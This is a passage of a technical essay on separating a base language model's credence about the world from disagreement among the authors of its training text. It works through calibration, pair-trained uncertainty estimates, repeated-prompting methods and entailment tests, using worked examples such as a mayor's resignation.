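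A model can be perfectly calibrated to truth and still fail to separate shared myths from facts, which is the failure that matters most here. Suppose that on every question in a test, 70% of authors give the same answer, and that this answer is correct on 70% of the questions and a shared myth on the other 30%. A model that gives the popular answer a probability of 0.7 each time is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the myths the same probability as the facts.

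A supporter can fairly reply that base models do much better than a table. Their confidence varies from question to question and is higher where they are more often right, including on problems they have to solve rather than look up. This is good evidence that a network contains information about its chances of being right. But a modern weather program also gives different, well-calibrated forecasts for days unlike any before, and most people would not infer that it believes them. Belief also doesn't require good calibration, since many badly calibrated people have beliefs.

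Nakkiran and colleagues describe their kind of calibration as one measure of how close a model's distribution is to that of its training text. Where that text is an answer key, someone betting on a factual question could sensibly adopt a base model's 0.7 as her own credence, just as a farmer might adopt the figure in the weather table. She would not have the same reason to adopt the averaged distribution on diets or conspiracy theories, where a model that matches the text also reproduces its mistakes.

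## Telling uncertainty about the world from disagreement among authors

The averaged distribution can depend on a credence about the world without being equal to it. If a base model has a credence about whether some event happened, both that credence and what the model has learned about the people writing about the event should affect its predictions of what they will write. The problem is recovering the credence from those predictions.

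### One distribution, many credences

Let *w* stand for a state of the world and *a*, as before, for a kind of author. The author mixture then becomes

p(x) = Σ p(w) p(a | w) p(x | w, a),

where the sum runs over all states of the world and all kinds of author. Here p(w) is the world credence. The author weights p(a | w) can depend on the world, since a real hoax would probably have produced more sceptics. The last factor is the probability that an author of kind *a* writes *x* if the world is in state *w*.

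Take a question about a small town a century ago, "Did the mayor resign?", and suppose that the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3. In the symbols used earlier for the Moon, *c* is now its credence that the mayor resigned, and *y*₁ and *y*₀ are the probabilities that an author writes "yes" if he did and if he did not. These invented combinations all produce 0.7:

| Credence *c* | *y*₁ | *y*₀ |
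|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.7 | any value |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the model's view is that the mayor probably stayed in office and that everyone lies about it. The 0.7 alone gives no reason to prefer one row to another.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove a similar result about how much a model still has to learn. They measure this by the model's expected extra log loss compared with a predictor that has the correct distribution. For any output distribution over *K* possible answers, the correct distribution might be the same, in which case the extra loss is zero. It might also put all its probability on the answer to which the model gives the lowest probability, in which case the extra loss is at least log *K*. So the output alone does not determine the extra loss.

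A 70/30 split in next-token probability can have at least four causes. Authors may disagree about whether the mayor resigned. They may all agree, while the model lacks information about what they agree on. The event may still be unsettled, as when people write about whether next year's mayor will resign. Or authors may have two ways of saying the same thing, such as "yes" and "he did".

Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more information would remove it, and aleatoric if it comes from variation that would remain. For a predictor of text, disagreement among authors is aleatoric, because learning more about the mayor doesn't reveal who will write next. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) illustrates the distinction with two sets of pictures. In one set, every picture is ambiguous between a vase and a face. The other mixes clear vases with clear faces, but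 a classifier hasn't seen enough examples to tell them apart. The classifier gives "vase" a probability of 0.5 for both sets.

Different wordings are the easiest of the four causes to deal with, because one can group answers by meaning before counting them. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, do this for computer programs, treating two programs as the same answer if a check finds no input on which they behave differently. Another cause is ambiguity in the question, which clarification should reduce. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tested this on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Clarification reduced uncertainty by 37% for questions classed as ambiguous, but also by 24% for questions classed as gaps in the model's knowledge, so the method separates the two only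 roughly.

### Two documents about the same event

Considering more than one document helps separate the model's ignorance from disagreement among authors. In case A, everyone who writes about the mayor has read the town records and reports them honestly, but the model has not learned what the records say. Its credence that he resigned is 0.7. In case B, the model is certain that he resigned, but 30% of authors deny it. The model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 in both cases. Now suppose that two authors write about the mayor independently.

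| What the two authors write | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both "yes" | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| One "yes" and one "no" | 0 | 0.42 |
| Both "no" | 0.30 | 0.09 |

In case A, the documents always agree. In case B, they disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

Suppose the first author answers "no". In case A this shows that the resignation did not happen, so the probability that the second author answers "yes" falls from 0.7 to 0. In case B it stays at 0.7, because the model's predictions already allow for some authors denying the resignation, and the first author's answer is no evidence about the second's. So a credence about the world can show up in the correlation between different authors' answers, even though the average is the same in both cases.

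The covariance of the two answers measures this. It is the probability that both authors write "yes" minus the square of the probability that one does, which is 0.70 − 0.49 = 0.21 in case A and 0.49 − 0.49 = 0 in case B. In terms of the earlier quantities, it equals

c(1 − c)(y₁ − y₀)².

*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* gives an identity that divides the total uncertainty in a prediction *p* into two parts:

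p(1 − p) = average of f(1 − f) + variance of f.

Here *f* is the true share of "yes" answers, which can vary among questions that the model cannot tell apart. The first part is aleatoric and the second is epistemic. The total is 0.21 in both cases, but it is all epistemic in case A and all aleatoric in case B.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to a model that estimates from an X-ray a 50% probability that the bone needs a cast. The scan may be ambiguous, or it may be one of a group of clear scans that the model cannot tell apart. If each scan comes with one doctor's opinion, the data look the same in both cases. If each scan comes with two independent opinions, the doctors disagree half the time on ambiguous scans and never on clear ones.

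However, the covariance reflects any cause the authors share, which need not be the fact in question. Suppose the model is certain that the mayor resigned, but gives a probability of 0.3 to an early newspaper having printed that he stayed and every later writer having copied it. Two documents then always agree, so the pair probabilities are the same as in case A, even though the model is certain about the mayor. A covariance of zero doesn't prove certainty either. If 70% of authors would say that he resigned whether or not he did, the pair probabilities match case B whatever the model's credence is.

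### Training models on pairs of answers

Training on single answers does not directly teach a model how independent answers to the same question vary together. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (*Experts Don't Cheat*, 2024) therefore train models on pairs of independent answers, to predict the second after seeing the first. They compare this to letting a student look at a neighbour's paper, which doesn't help a student who already knows the answer. Similarly, the amount the model's prediction changes after it sees the first answer shows how much it had left to learn.

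They prove that a model is calibrated on pairs exactly when it is "second-order calibrated". This means that it reports both the right average and the right amount of variation around it, among the questions it cannot tell apart. From such a model one can calculate a confidence for any answer:

confidence = p(answer) / p(same answer again | answer).

The confidence in "no" is 0.3/1 = 0.3 in case A and 0.3/0.3 = 1 in case B. The probability that an answer is one no author would give is at most one minus the confidence in that answer.

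To test this on language, Johnson and colleagues trained a small transformer on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π", paired with randomly chosen true statements about the digit, such as how to spell it or that it is even. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, its confidence was 0.094 that the digit's name is spelled S-E-V-E-N and 0.53 that the digit is even. Both numbers are about right, since one digit in ten is a seven and half are even. Over the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was generally a little below the theorem's limit. The confidence sometimes came out above 1, which cannot happen in a calibrated model.

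The method also worked on images. On small photographs, each labelled by more than fifty people, the best pair-trained model's estimates of its own ignorance had a calibration error of 0.009, compared with 0.039 for the best existing method. When the researchers scrambled the middle of each picture and added extra classes, the errors were 0.011 and 0.089.

A third experiment shows that an average over well-informed authors can be wrong even when every author is right. The researchers trained a model to imitate experts crossing a frozen lake, part of which was unsafe. The experts always knew which part to avoid, but the model could see the unsafe part only half the time. When it couldn't, simple imitation would have sent it across at random. Knowing one expert's route helped predict another's, so confidence in these random routes was low. A program that rejected low-confidence routes went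 around the lake.

These results depend on the authors being informed and honest. In case B, the method gives "no" a confidence of 1 even though "no" is false, because it measures only whether authors ever write that answer. In the experiment with π, authors never wrote anything false, so any answer they might give was true. Pair training can therefore distinguish a model's ignorance of what authors write from variation among the authors, but inferring what happened from what they write requires a further assumption.

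Ahdritz and colleagues extend the method from two answers to any number *k*. A model calibrated on groups of *k* answers gives good estimates of the first *k* moments of the true shares, which are their average, their variance and so on. They point out that some data never come in groups. For example, a patient has only one outcome. Much writing about obscure events has a similar limitation, because only one person wrote about them or everyone else copied that person.

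### When one author writes twice

Two documents by the same author also tend to agree. Suppose that no author in case B ever changes their answer. Two documents by one author then always agree, as in case A, even though the model is certain about the mayor. If the second document is by the first author with probability *s*, the two documents disagree with probability 0.42(1 − *s*). When *s* is one half, the probability of disagreement is 0.21, and the probability of "yes" after a first "no" is 0.35. Someone who did not know *s* could mistake these results for the model's partial ignorance about the mayor.

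The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty covers ignorance about authors as well as ignorance about the world. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) defines it as the uncertainty that would disappear if one could see unlimited answers from the same source. In its example, a teacher who had seen a student answer very many questions could predict the student's other answers, apart from random variation. But the teacher would have learned the student's beliefs, which may be false.

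This is a serious difficulty for methods that work by prompting, because text that follows an answer usually belongs to the same document. *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Yadkori et al., 2024) proposes such a method. As Sharma and David describe it, a program asks the model a question repeatedly, each time including the model's earlier answers in the prompt. It then calculates the mutual information between successive answers, which measures how much one answer tells us about the next, and takes strong dependence as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. For two independent authors, the mutual information would be 0.61 in case A, using natural logarithms, and 0 in case B. But if a base model treats its earlier "no" as written by the same author who is writing now, the answers will also depend on each other in case B.

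Sharma and David adapted the method to computer programs and found that models with higher measured uncertainty were less often correct. They call the correlation strong in their abstract but weak in their introduction. Program correctness is a favourable case because a wrong program fails its tests no matter how many people would have written it.

Tomov and colleagues tested the repeated-prompting method on questions with several right answers, the case it was designed for. Their score is the probability that a method correctly ranks two questions by how much the model has left to learn, so guessing gives 0.5. On trivia questions with a single right answer, the method scored 0.80 to 0.90 with three base models. It scored 0.53 to 0.60 on one set of questions that mostly had several right answers, and 0.60 to 0.66 on another. They think the method relies on unrealistic assumptions about how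 models react to misleading information in a prompt.

The test is limited because its scores measure how well a method detects ignorance of what people write, on questions where all the answers are correct. For example, one question asks for the name of a princess in *Frozen*, and the "correct" distribution is 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna because Wikipedia contains 188 passages supporting Elsa and 91 supporting Anna. If the method can't distinguish ignorance from this harmless variety, it is unlikely to distinguish ignorance from disagreement, since variety and disagreement look much the same in a prompt.

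### Working back from the text to a credence

Someone who knows how reliable the authors are can work backwards. The formula for the output was p("yes") = c y₁ + (1 − c) y₀, and solving it for *c* gives

c = (p("yes") − y₀) / (y₁ − y₀).

If authors write "yes" 95% of the time when it is true and 45% of the time when it is false, a probability of 0.7 for "yes" corresponds to a credence of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. If the second rate is 10% instead, the credence is 0.6/0.85 ≈ 0.71. For any claim X, if an author asserts X with probability *y*₁ when it is true and *y*₀ when it is false, a probability *p* for the assertion corresponds to a credence of (*p* − *y*₀)/(*y*₁ − *y*₀).

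The formula divides by zero when *y*₁ = *y*₀, as in the earlier case of a hoax that would have changed nothing people wrote. It is also unreliable when the two rates are close. With *y*₁ at 0.72 and *y*₀ at 0.68, an output of 0.70 gives a credence of 0.5, but an output of 0.71 gives 0.75. An error of one percentage point in the prediction thus changes the credence by 25 points. The two rates are likely to be close for contested claims, where people's opinions depend more on their politics or their friends than on evidence.

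The two rates are hard to find. One can count how often authors are right on questions with known answers, but people who are reliable about rivers may not be reliable about diets. One could also try to get *y*₀ from the model by starting the prompt with a statement that the mayor stayed in office. But that statement would change the author weights, as the forum-style prompt about the Moon does, so the result would show little about what the original mix of authors would write if he really had stayed.

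Groups of documents can supply part of the missing information, but pairs are not enough. Suppose one author writes "yes" with probability 0.7 and two independent authors both write "yes" with probability 0.55, so that the covariance is 0.06. These numbers fit a credence of 0.5 if *y*₁ is about 0.94 and *y*₀ is about 0.46, but they also fit a credence of 0.8 if *y*₁ is about 0.82 and *y*₀ is about 0.21.

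Three documents almost settle it. Let *m* be the probability that one author writes "yes", *v* the covariance of two answers, and

t = P(three "yes") − 3m P(two "yes") + 2m³.

If the world has only two relevant states and the authors write independently in each, then

t/v = (1 − 2c)(y₁ − y₀) and (y₁ − y₀)² = (t/v)² + 4v.

If the probability that all three authors write "yes" is 0.463, then *t* is −0.006, t/v is −0.1, and the squared difference between the rates is 0.25, so the difference is either 0.5 or −0.5. If it is 0.5, the credence that the mayor resigned is 0.6, and authors write "yes" 90% of the time if he resigned and 40% if he did not. If it is −0.5, the credence is 0.4 and the two rates are swapped.

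More documents, however many, would not show which of these two solutions is right, because both assign the same probability to every collection of answers. Choosing the first requires assuming that people are more likely to say the mayor resigned if he did. This assumption about the authors' honesty is sensible for most questions, but their answers can't establish it. The calculation also can't detect the copied newspaper error, since it would treat the error as the fact.

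### What pairs of sentences reveal

One can also look at how different claims occur together. Merrill and colleagues, who separated the frequency of a sentence from the probability that it is true, used this to prove that text probabilities contain information about meaning. One sentence entails another if the first cannot be true without the second being true. Their first theorem is about "uniformly truthful" speakers, who choose at random among all the sentences that are true according to their own beliefs. If every speaker is like this, *x* entails *y* exactly when

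p(xy) = p(xx),

that is, when a speaker is as likely to write *x* and then *y* as to write *x* twice.

Suppose a third of speakers believe that John has no cats, a third that he has one and a third that he has two. Each speaker writes two sentences, choosing from those they believe among "John has no cats", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats". Only the last group writes "John has two cats", and they are equally likely to write "John has a cat" each time. The probability that a speaker is in this group and writes any particular ordered pair of these two sentences is therefore 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. So "two cats" followed by "a cat" is as likely as "two cats" twice, and "two cats" does entail "a cat". The test correctly fails in the other direction. "A cat" followed by "two cats" has probability 1/12, but "a cat" twice has probability 5/12, because speakers who believe he has one cat always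 write "John has a cat".

The general proof works the same way. The two probabilities are sums over belief states, and each state in which *x* and *y* are both true adds the same amount to both sums. A state in which *x* is true and *y* is false adds only to p(xx). So the sums are equal only if there is no such state, which means that *x* entails *y*.

The theorem requires speakers who write only what they believe. A liar who believed that John has one cat could write "John has two cats" twice but would never write "John has a cat", and the two probabilities would no longer be equal. Honest mistakes don't affect the result, because the proof depends on what speakers believe, not on what is true, so the theorem doesn't provide a world credence. It shows which claims speakers believe together, and the result would be the same if John had no cats and everyone were wrong about him. Having one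 author for both sentences complicates the mayor case, but here the method depends on it, because the shared cause that the pairs reveal is the author's beliefs.

Real people don't choose true sentences at random. The second theorem covers speakers who try to be informative and brief, as in the formula given earlier. For them, *x* entails *y* exactly when

p(xy) / p(x, end) = p(yy) / p(y, end),

where "end" means that the text stops there. If *x* entails *y*, adding *y* after *x* is as pointless as repeating *y*. Merrill and colleagues estimate that checking this by counting would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences for sentences of four words and about 10¹⁷ for sentences of ten, so in practice one has to rely on a model's estimates.

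Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried this with models from GPT-2 to Llama 2 in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* On several large collections of sentence pairs, the test detected entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction. The models gave entailed sentences more probability than the theory allows. Models that predicted text better generally showed this reversal more strongly. Pairs whose entailment depended on words like "and" and "or" followed the original theory instead.

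The likely reason is that people repeat themselves. In books, news, reviews and other texts, the researchers found that between about 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences already followed logically from the five before them. They estimate that speakers who always avoided redundancy would write such sentences at most about once in 100,000. For example, one reviewer complaining about the fruit in a beer added, "Not an orange- a lemon." People also end arguments by stating conclusions the reader could have drawn. The researchers say errors in the models might explain the reversal instead, since transformers tend to copy earlier text and so may overestimate p(yy).

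The models' probabilities contained information about meaning, but someone who trusted the theorem would have interpreted it backwards. Inferring a credence about the world from text carries a similar risk, because it depends on an accurate account of why people write what they write. Researchers could discover the mistake about entailment by checking against labelled examples, but a disputed claim about the world may have no such labels.

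### Facts and common beliefs inside a network

Since output alone is not enough, one might look inside the network for a state that corresponds to p(w). The chess and encyclopedia experiments showed that networks represent kinds of author, so a separate representation of the facts would complete the joint model. Storing each fact once might be efficient, because a single fact affects many kinds of text. The Moon landings, for example, affect museum catalogues, geologists' papers on lunar rock and engineers' memoirs, most of which never mention a hoax.

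A widespread belief can help a network predict text even if it is false. In many stories, vampires have no reflection, and knowing this helps to predict what characters notice, what they say and how the plot turns. Within those stories, the rule is as reliable as most of chemistry. A network has to learn which contexts the rule applies in, but the same is true of many facts, such as which side of the road people drive on. So the range of contexts in which a stored claim is useful doesn't show whether it is true or fictional.

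The probe results are not encouraging, but they are indirect. Tomov and colleagues trained probes on the three base models' internal activity to predict how far each model's answers were from the correct distribution. On questions with several right answers, the probes scored 0.56 to 0.65, little better than repeated prompting. The researchers conclude that the probes found nothing beyond what the output already showed. However, their correct distributions came from Wikipedia counts, so the probes could have scored this poorly even if the models stored facts separately from common beliefs.

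A more direct test would use claims on which truth and common belief differ, such as popular myths. However, a probe that correctly classified myths as false might only be detecting what careful authors write, since they reject myths too. To rule that out, researchers would need claims that careful authors also get wrong. They can't yet identify today's examples, but they could use old ones. For much of the twentieth century, doctors attributed most stomach ulcers to stress and acid, but we now know that a bacterium causes many of them. If a network trained only on text from that period had an internal state that favoured infection while its output favoured stress, that would be good evidence of a credence about the world distinct from anything its authors believed. A failure would be less informative, because the text of the time may not have contained enough evidence to reach the right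 answer.
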